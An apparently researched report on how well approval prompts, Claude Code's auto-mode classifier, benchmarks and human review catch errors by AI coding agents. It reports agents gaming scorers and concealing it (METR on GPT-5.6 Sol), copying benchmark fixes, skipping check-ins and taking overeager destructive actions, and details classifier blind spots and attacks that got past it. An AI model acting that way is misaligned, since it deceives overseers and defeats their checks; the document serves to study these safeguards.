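IMDA also gives advice on keeping *d* high. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and an organisation can require a written reason before someone approves or rejects a high-risk action. The organisation should track how often people overrule the agent and how quickly they answer, since very few refusals or very fast answers may mean they are approving without thinking. When nobody is available to approve an action, it should not go ahead.

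Under the framework, limits in the software are preferable to instructions in the agent's prompt for high-risk actions. Its advice about OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, includes a warning that an agent may bypass or "forget" instructions. In a small example of this, Claude Code skipped two check-ins in the Hedwig test.

The framework describes how several companies do this. Dayos, which automates office work, replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. Dayos first scored every type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier. For these, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who made the request confirms it, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between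 two systems, the agent works out the cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent has no role in the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and putting software into production.

Every two weeks, a reviewer at Dayos checks a sample of the work in the lowest tier. That is soon enough for errors that someone can still reverse, though it would be much too late for a leaked customer list. The sample also gives the company an idea of how often errors happen. IMDA's account is a useful example of how a company can sort its work, but it gives no error rates for the system, so readers can't tell whether Dayos sorted its work correctly.

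Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking. By default it requests approval to edit files, and that approval lasts until the session ends. Approval to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. Permanent approval saves many prompts, but the agent can still edit the tests that an approved test command runs. Tencent also monitors for suspicious commands and can request fresh approval for one the user already allowed, though a monitor that checked only the command's text would miss a change to the tests.

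Companies also reserve some recruitment decisions for people. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, lets agents score and rank applicants, but recruiters and hiring managers decide who is shortlisted and who is hired. An applicant wrongly left off the shortlist may never learn of the mistake, so nobody would report it.

### How auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code's auto mode also sorts actions by risk, but usually has a model make the decision in place of the user. Anthropic describes three tiers:

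1. The agent can read files, search the code and use other tools that don't change anything. It can also do whatever the user has specifically allowed, such as running a program that formats code. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as permission to run any shell command.
2. The agent can edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those edits later with a program such as Git.
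3. Everything else goes to a second model, the classifier, before it happens. This includes shell commands, requests to websites, and changes to files outside the project.

Since the second tier lets edits to the project through, auto mode does nothing about a wrong date formula.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model checks the action again, reasoning before it decides. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower stage runs only occasionally.

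The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also doesn't receive what the tools return, such as the text of a web page, because an attacker would plant instructions there. If a page tells the agent to send passwords to a stranger and the agent tries to, the classifier receives the tool call but not the page's instructions.

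Without this information, if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a particular job on a shared computer, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic also tried giving the classifier everything, but that made it worse at catching overeager actions. When given only the tool calls, it caught the most overeager actions but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

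A separate program scans tool output for prompt injection and, if something looks suspicious, adds a warning before the output reaches the agent.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops.

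### How often auto mode is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for the fast filter alone and for both stages together:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions let through (52 real actions) | Data leaks let through (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage lets through a larger number of dangerous actions, but without it auto mode would be very annoying. If all 200 of the billing agent's commands went to the classifier, the fast filter alone would wrongly block about 17. With both stages, the expected number is 0.8. Most blocks would probably still be mistakes. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, the classifier would correctly block about eight out of 10,000 actions and wrongly block about 40. This is tolerable because after a wrong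 block the agent usually needs only one more attempt, and the user doesn't have to do anything.

The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday use, because it comes from actions Claude really attempted. It is also the least precise, because with 52 actions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The actions came from sessions at Anthropic in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

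In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request, and the agent might do it by overwriting the shared history of the code, which the user had not agreed to.

With a false-negative rate of 17%, *d* is 0.83. In the billing example, auto mode would reduce the expected loss over 200 commands from $4,000 to $680. The expected loss would be $3,456 with a user who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands and $4 with the sandbox. The two catch rates come from different sets of dangerous commands, so the comparison is rough. Auto mode's check takes none of the user's time unless it blocks something, and Anthropic stopped charging users on its main subscription plans for the classifier in August 2026.

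Anthropic says that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off permission prompts, but arguably worse for someone who carefully reviews every action. The first group is large, since by August a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code started with the prompts turned off.

Two outside organisations have tested auto mode since March, and Anthropic published the results of both. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, found attacks that got past the classifier. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it protects. On a second set of attacks, which Anthropic hadn't seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed. Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection against three Claude models running in auto mode, and none of the attacks succeeded. Almost none succeeded against Anthropic's latest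 models without auto mode either, so the test is better evidence of the models' resistance to prompt injection than of the classifier's effectiveness.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. Enterprise customers, and people who use Claude through the API or another company's cloud, still had to turn it on themselves. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, on the same three plans, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their default changed. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include running the billing script on the live database.

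## How often the work is wrong after the tests pass

The 5% chance of a serious error in the finished billing fix was a guess. With the other numbers unchanged, half an hour of reading is worthwhile only if that chance, *p*, is above 3%.

Most people review a change after its tests have passed, so they need to know how often passing work is still wrong. Researchers' estimates differ enormously, partly because they studied different models and tasks, and partly because they define "wrong" differently.

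### What maintainers would turn away

SWE-bench Verified grades an agent's fix by running tests that the agent never saw. In March, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether maintainers would merge the fixes that pass. It paid four maintainers from three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 fixes by five models. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the fixes had passed the hidden tests.

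The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years ago and accepted only 68%. Maintainers evidently disagree a lot about what is good enough, so METR scaled its results to count the human fixes as 100%. Even on that scale, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' test-passing changes. Without the scaling, they accepted between a third and a half of them.

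*p* isn't necessarily 0.5, because some of the rejected changes worked and were merely long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't fix the bug or broke something else. The agents had only one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting and feedback could solve many of the problems. The tasks were also small, with human fixes changing about 17 lines on average.

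The kind of fault also differed between models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely changed, but many code changes that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement was mostly in code quality. A 2026 model would probably do better, though METR's data can't show by how much.

Counting merged pull requests on GitHub is no substitute for a blind review like this. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 agent pull requests by hand and concluded that the outcome alone isn't enough to judge the agent. Maintainers may reject a change because of how the project works, and people may have helped a lot with a change that was merged. In infrastructure code, which describes servers, networks and permissions, *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026)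 found that projects merged openly agent-written changes less often for nearly every type of change. Changes made with undisclosed agents didn't have this disadvantage. Reviewers may check work more closely when it is labeled as an agent's, or developers may supervise disclosed agents less.

### Passing the tests the agent chose

Users often have weaker evidence than METR's hidden tests, because they see only the tests the agent decided to run. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) classified 893 attempts at benchmark tasks in which Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, got one of its own test runs to pass. In 52% of these attempts, the agent had run the file or module that holds the benchmark's hidden tests. Of the fixes in that group, 28% still failed the hidden tests, compared with 40% when the agent ran other tests from the project or only a script of its own.

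A wrong fix can pass even when the agent runs the right test file, because the agent's copy of that file doesn't yet include the hidden tests. The billing agent's own test has a similar gap because it stops at February.

Letting the agent keep working rarely helped. With one agent program, 25–34% of the runs that passed a self-test did so with a faulty fix, and only 2–6% later reached a working one. A larger model would probably do better on all these measures. The hidden tests also reject some correct fixes, as OpenAI's audits below show, so some of the 28% may have been correct.

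Sometimes the tests don't check the agent's claim. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 fixes that agents wrote to speed up slow code and that maintainers merged. Nine brought no significant gain on the main workload or made it worse. In 17 of the 28 cases with tests, the tests also passed on the old code. Such tests can still show that the program gives the same answers as before, but not that it got faster. Nearly half the fixes changed how the program handled inputs that their tests didn't cover.

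Another way to estimate *p* is to count how many changes later need repair. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged agent pull requests and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. If 5% of human changes need fixing, for example, about 8% of agent changes would. The gap is modest, but the count leaves out faults that nobody has noticed yet and covers only work that somebody had already accepted.

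The changes that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the others when people merged them. The clearest warning sign was the number of commits in the change. This makes selective verification harder, because it relies on someone picking out the risky changes beforehand. Both this study and the one on slow code probably describe agents from 2025.

### Code that works but isn't secure

A functional test checks that a program does something it should, so it can miss a security fault, which is usually something extra that the program allows. For instance, if the billing agent removes the check on who is asking for an invoice, a test that customers can open their own invoices will still pass, even though they can now open other customers' invoices too.

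For most features, the things that shouldn't work far outnumber the things that should. The person who writes the request usually mentions only what should work, so an agent that stops when its tests pass has no reason to check the rest.

To measure this, a benchmark has to score the same code for both function and security. Suppose 80% of an agent's solutions work, and 60% both work and are secure. Then a quarter of the working solutions are insecure (20 ÷ 80). Users need to know that fraction after the functional tests pass, and they can't work it out from an average of the two scores or from the first score alone.

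Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 vibe-coded applications that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them. The audit counts whole applications, so *p* for a single change could be much lower than 0.9. If an application consists of 50 separate changes, a 4.5% chance of a vulnerability in each would leave about 90% of applications with at least one (1 − 0.955⁵⁰ ≈ 0.9). Many applications written by people also have vulnerabilities, so the figure alone doesn't show that agents are worse. Jha and colleagues say the field still needs shared benchmarks for the security of vibe coding.

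### Getting the score without doing the task

An automatic scorer checks a proxy for the task, such as whether a set of tests passes, so an agent can satisfy it with a shortcut like StrongDM's function that always returned "true". Developers train models partly on tasks scored this way, and the training may reward such shortcuts.

METR (2026) ran into the problem in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

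| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The last row is the most worrying for users who hand work to an agent, because if they see only that the tests passed, they count every undetected cheat as a success. The agent's own account may not reveal the cheating, since METR also noted that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour.

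None of this gives a rate for everyday work. METR points out that the wording of the task and the prompts can affect how often a model cheats, and its tasks are not a sample of what people ask for at work. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions as a result.)

Models can also look up answers they were supposed to work out. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied existing solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor's researchers found Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successes on the same benchmark. When the researchers cut off the sources it was using, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

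The drop is smaller than you might expect from the 63%. Retrieved fixes made up about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently have worked out most of them itself. The lower score is still the better guide to the billing fix, because nobody has published a solution for the model to retrieve.

### Tests that reject correct work

Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

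In one task, the hidden tests called a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the request, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another, the description covered one bug, but the tests also checked the fixes for two others.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that were difficult for o3. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left 19% of tasks unsolved. Faulty tasks could explain most of these failures, though the exact share can't be calculated from these figures. Some of the answers were in the models' training data, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description.

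OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. Neither group reviewed the tasks the filter had passed.

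Most of the faults penalise correct work, but some can let an incomplete fix pass. In 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers most often blamed tests that checked too little, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

If 23–25% of the tasks tend to reject correct work, a model that solves them without copying fixes is unlikely to score much above 75%. The best models had reached 80.3%, but copying may have inflated their scores. With the sources of those fixes cut off in Cursor's test, Opus 4.8 scored 73.0%. The comparison is rough because models can pass some of the broken tasks anyway, but it suggests that Opus 4.8 solved most of the tasks that reliably accept correct work.

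A company's own tests can have the same faults. The billing program might have an old test that expects no invoice in February for a customer who joined on the 31st. A correct fix would fail that test, and an agent told to make all the tests pass might put the bug back.

### Routine work is usually right

Willison's and Nakazawa's confidence in their agents rests on the impressions of two experienced programmers, but a newer benchmark gives it some support.

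Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, set out to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change. Their company, Cognition, makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and listed the conditions a change would have to meet. A change scores zero if it fails any essential condition; otherwise, its score depends on finer points of quality. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they have to fail. This check would have exposed many of the tests in the study of slow code.

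In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. Since each set contains the one before it, the averages also give approximate scores for the easier tasks:

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8's score |
| --- | --- |
| Easiest 50 | about 87% |
| Middle 50 | about 55% |
| Hardest 50 | 13.4% |

A change can meet every essential condition and still score less than 100%. So on the easiest 50 tasks, at most about 13% of attempts failed an essential condition, including any that would have failed ordinary tests. If Cognition ranked the tasks by how badly models did on them, the ranking itself created some of the spread between the rows.

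Users wouldn't notice some of the failures. One task required a new function to print all warnings. Opus 4.8 repeatedly used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The program displayed the right text, but the change failed because the lines could end up in different places if someone later altered the function.

Newer models do better on the difficult tasks. LLM Reference, which collects benchmark results, lists a score of 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the hardest 100 tasks in October 2026. That isn't strictly comparable with the 34.3%, because it comes from version 1.1 of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version gives zero to runs that made unfair use of the internet. This rule should lower scores if it affects them at all, so much of the improvement is probably real.

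The infrastructure study similarly describes modifying existing files as promising work to delegate to agents. But it recommends targeted checks, particularly for permissions and destructive changes, when an agent creates, extends, migrates or removes something.

### When no test can settle the answer

Research is much harder to test than a small bug fix, because nobody can write a test for whether a paper answers its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables is getting data unlike what it was built for.

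An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and additional computing credit. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers with code to reproduce every result. Beforehand, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators for predictions, and nine of the 11 who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

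Both papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with reasonable ideas, tested them on small or hand-picked data and gave up on them too soon. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work and concluded that no such signal was useful. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap".

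AI reviewers checked the agents' drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But they listed the serious problems alongside dozens of minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. In up to fifteen rounds, the agents' self-review never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues can't say how well the AI reviewers could tell strong papers from weak ones, because both papers were weak.

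The agents' code ran and their results were reproducible, but their conclusions didn't follow from those results. Cheating doesn't explain this. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading an agent's work. They had also spent months on their own answers and might have preferred them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had similar results, so the problem wasn't specific to one model. The study is probably a better guide than the coding benchmarks to how an agent would do on a market analysis or a policy report, where the recommendation can be bad even if every calculation is correct.

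### What *p* depends on

How completely someone has specified the task seems to matter most. An agent that adds a standard feature to a well-tested program has examples to follow and tests that represent what people want. In the billing fix, nobody wrote down what should happen in March or which customers had special agreements, so its *p* should be higher than for other changes of the same size.

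*p* also depends on which tests the work has passed, whether those tests fail on the old code, and which model produced the work. A company that switches models therefore can't assume its old error rate still applies.

Finally, people have to decide what counts as an error. Clumsy code that prints the right invoices is acceptable in a program the company will throw away next month, but it is a problem in one that ten people will maintain for years.

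None of these studies had maintainers blindly judge test-passing changes by a model released in 2026. They also don't measure how much of such a model's working code is insecure, or how often it gets a company's private business rules wrong. The existing figures suggest that 5% is a reasonable guess for the billing fix, and perhaps a low one, but they aren't enough to confirm it.

A company could estimate its own error rate by checking a random sample of changes, but the sample would have to be large. Among 40 changes, an error rate of 2% would produce about one faulty change and a rate of 5% would produce two, a difference too small to distinguish the two rates. Among 200 changes, the expected numbers are four and ten. If reviewers notice only half the faults, though, they will find about two or five, and the company's estimate will be half the true rate.

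## How much human checking catches

The calculations for the billing fix used two values of *d*, the chance that a check catches an error. The value for a person approving commands was 13.6%, which Anthropic measured, and the value for a person reviewing the finished change was a guess of 50%. The measured figure can't replace the guess because the two tasks are so different. A user approving a command glances at a line or two in the middle of other work, while a reviewer may spend half an hour looking for mistakes.

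### One dangerous prompt per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

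The command was blocked by 143 testers, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers blocked six that it allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

In this experiment, having a person review the commands that the classifier let through would have helped very little. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5%, so the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. A reviewer who saw only a few prompts a day might also do better than the testers, who had to answer all of them.

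### How far the 13.6% applies

The gap is too large to be explained by chance, since sampling error alone would put the testers' rate between about 12% and 16%. But the testers may not have behaved like people at work. They had no database of their own to lose, so they may have cared less than a programmer whose customers' records were at risk. But they also knew they were being watched, which usually makes people more careful.

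Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. Anthropic also doesn't list the commands it used. A professional who reads a "clearly dangerous" command should usually recognise it, so the test may mostly have measured whether people were reading at all. Subtler commands would probably be harder for both people and auto mode to catch. Auto mode caught only 83% of the 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's March tests.

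Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked during the experiment. A tester who refused every command would have scored 100%. Auto mode probably didn't score 89% by blocking too much, because in March it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the average doesn't show whether everyone catches about one in seven, or whether one person in seven reads every prompt and catches nearly every dangerous command while the other six read nothing. In the second case, a careful user would lose protection by switching to auto mode, even though most users would gain it. Anthropic claims only that auto mode is safer than a typical user.

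Developers seem to differ a lot in how closely they supervise agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers to rate how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). The ratings varied much more between developers than between activities. Even for testing, where developers might be expected to supervise less, 12% reported supervising closely. The ratings are self-reported, though, and a developer who believes they supervise closely may still approve prompts without reading them.

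Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat as sessions went on, while the testers' fell from about 17% to about 5%. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, some of the decline could come from differences in who reached the fiftieth prompt, since people who approve without reading get there sooner.

### What users do with permission prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% when Anthropic wrote about auto mode in March. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9%.

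Users' settings are better evidence that many don't want to answer permission prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. By its count, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that allow nearly as much. With a rule allowing Python, the agent can write a script that deletes a folder and run it without asking. About 62% had at some point turned off prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

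So even a user who reads every prompt carefully may see only a fraction of what the agent does. In the billing example, a user with a rule that broadly allows Python might never be asked to approve the script that rewrites the invoice dates.

Users reject 39% of plans, but a rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught error. The user may prefer another approach, or may have changed their mind about what to build after seeing the plan.

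### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ran from 0, for something easy to reverse such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. A 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

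Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm (rated 7 or higher) that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic found a gap between the two modes at every severity level it tested.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, so manual sessions may involve more dangerous work.

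The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the monitoring flagged. Suppose each mode has 60 sessions with serious harm out of 100,000, and the monitoring flags all of them. If it flags 950 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions in total, the rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. The figures show that serious damage still happens when people approve actions by hand, but they can't show how much safer auto mode made its users, because Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode.

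### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users tend to stop approving each action and interrupt the agent when something looks wrong. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%.

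Anthropic interprets this as a gradual build-up of trust. It adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may simply have been adjusting the settings to their taste. People who disliked the tool or had a bad accident with it may also have left before their 750th session.

The study doesn't measure how many errors users catch by interrupting, and only some interruptions are about errors. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%. In others, they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

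Interrupting an agent works best for mistakes that take a while. A user has several minutes to notice that the agent is rewriting the whole billing program to fix one date, but a command that deletes a customer table may finish before the user has read it. A user who relies on interrupting therefore needs a sandbox or some other protection against fast, irreversible actions.

The same study found less human oversight of complex work. Among agents that companies built on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This is understandable because complex tasks take more steps, but someone who checks according to the stakes would often want to check complex work more. Claude partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the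 most complex tasks as on the simplest.

### Why people stop noticing

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. He had volunteers watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. The volunteers knew what to look for and had no other work to do, but he reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) that they missed more of the double jumps after the first half-hour.

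Rare targets are also easier to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping objects, a task somewhat like checking luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

People learn from experience how long to keep searching. After hundreds of images with no tool in them, they say "nothing there" sooner, and they are nearly always right. A programmer who has approved 50 harmless commands learns the same lesson. Dangerous commands may be much rarer than one in a hundred, and the programmer often gets no feedback after approving one. If the damage appears weeks later, they may not connect it with the command they approved.

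People may also scrutinise plans more partly because finding a reason to object to two plans in five encourages them to keep reading.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion instead of looking for other evidence, also makes human checking less reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research and found the bias in experts as well as beginners. Training and instructions did not reliably prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, as is normal for a programmer who runs an agent in order to do something else.

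None of these experiments involved shell commands, and a programmer can reason about a command in a way that a person watching a dial can't. Still, the results make the decline from 17% to 5% easy to believe. They also suggest that telling users to pay more attention won't help much, but showing them fewer, more relevant prompts might.

### How many faults code reviewers find

In the billing example, the finished change had a 5% chance of containing an error that would cost $2,000. A half-hour review that costs $30 is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than 30% of such errors (30 ÷ (0.05 × 2,000) = 0.3).

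One of the best-known studies of code review would put *d* far above that. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) describes 2,500 reviews at Cisco, which used review software sold by Cohen's company, SmartBear. Reviewers who went faster than about 450 lines an hour usually found fewer defects per line than average. SmartBear has since told customers that a review of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should find 70–90% of the defects.

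But the Cisco study counted the defects that reviewers found, and nobody knew how many they had missed. If reviewers find ten defects in one file and two in another, the second file may have fewer defects, or its reviewers may have missed more. The study is useful evidence about speed and attention, but it can't establish a catch rate of 70–90%.

Researchers need code with known faults to measure *d*. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. No developer found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. These reviewers knew they were looking for security faults, so a reviewer who opens the billing change to check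 some dates is even less likely to notice a missing access check.

Reviewers find more when they are told what to look for. In *Less Is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues gave 150 developers code to review that contained a vulnerability. Asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find it. Adding a security checklist didn't significantly improve on that. A company may therefore get more from asking one reviewer a specific question, such as whether a customer can see anyone else's invoices, than from asking three people to review the change generally.

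Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) wrote in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that only about 15% of review comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, and at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. Comments about maintainability can make a review worth doing, but they don't count toward *d* if the error in question is a wrong invoice.

A single catch rate for code review is therefore not very meaningful. A billing specialist would probably find the date error if asked to follow one customer through February and March, but might miss it if asked only whether the change looks all right. The 50% guess is plausible for the first kind of review and probably too high for the second, but none of these experiments tested this kind of error in code from a 2026 agent.

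### Reviewing with an AI's opinion in view

Many reviewers now read a model's comments before they look at the code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this in an experiment with 29 experts. The experts agreed with most of the problems the model listed, and they tended to concentrate on the places it flagged instead of searching the rest of the code.

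Reviewers who were given the model's review reported more minor problems than those who started from nothing, but they found no more serious ones and saved no time. A person who reads the model's comments first may therefore fail to provide the independent check the company is counting on. Reviewers could avoid some of this by writing down their own concerns before reading the model's, though the experiment didn't test that order.

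Agents also influence decisions that have no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference (working out cause and effect from data) analyse a fictional advice programme for farms and recommend whether to extend it. Each specialist made four analytical decisions, such as how to measure productivity. For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists didn't know about the coin flips, and the agent made the best honest case for the option it was assigned.

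Experts in one trial chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would be expected by chance. Some had stated a preference before hearing the agent's arguments. These experts changed their choice in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other option and in 6% when it agreed with them, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the trial.

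Both options were reasonable, so the specialists didn't make a mistake by agreeing, and the 86% doesn't directly measure *d*. An agent that knows more about the methods than its user may deserve some deference. Worryingly, though, people didn't seem to notice how much they had deferred. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

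The billing fix includes a decision of this kind. When a month has no 31st, the company could invoice on the last day of that month or the first day of the next. If the agent recommends the last day and the programmer agrees, the agreement is weak evidence that this choice suits the company, because the programmer might well have agreed to the first day if the agent had recommended that instead.

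### A company that doubled its pull requests

Experiments are short, but companies care about what happens when reviewers have to keep up for months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company of several hundred engineers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

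The company reached the target, but only in the tenth month, and review changed a lot in the process:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
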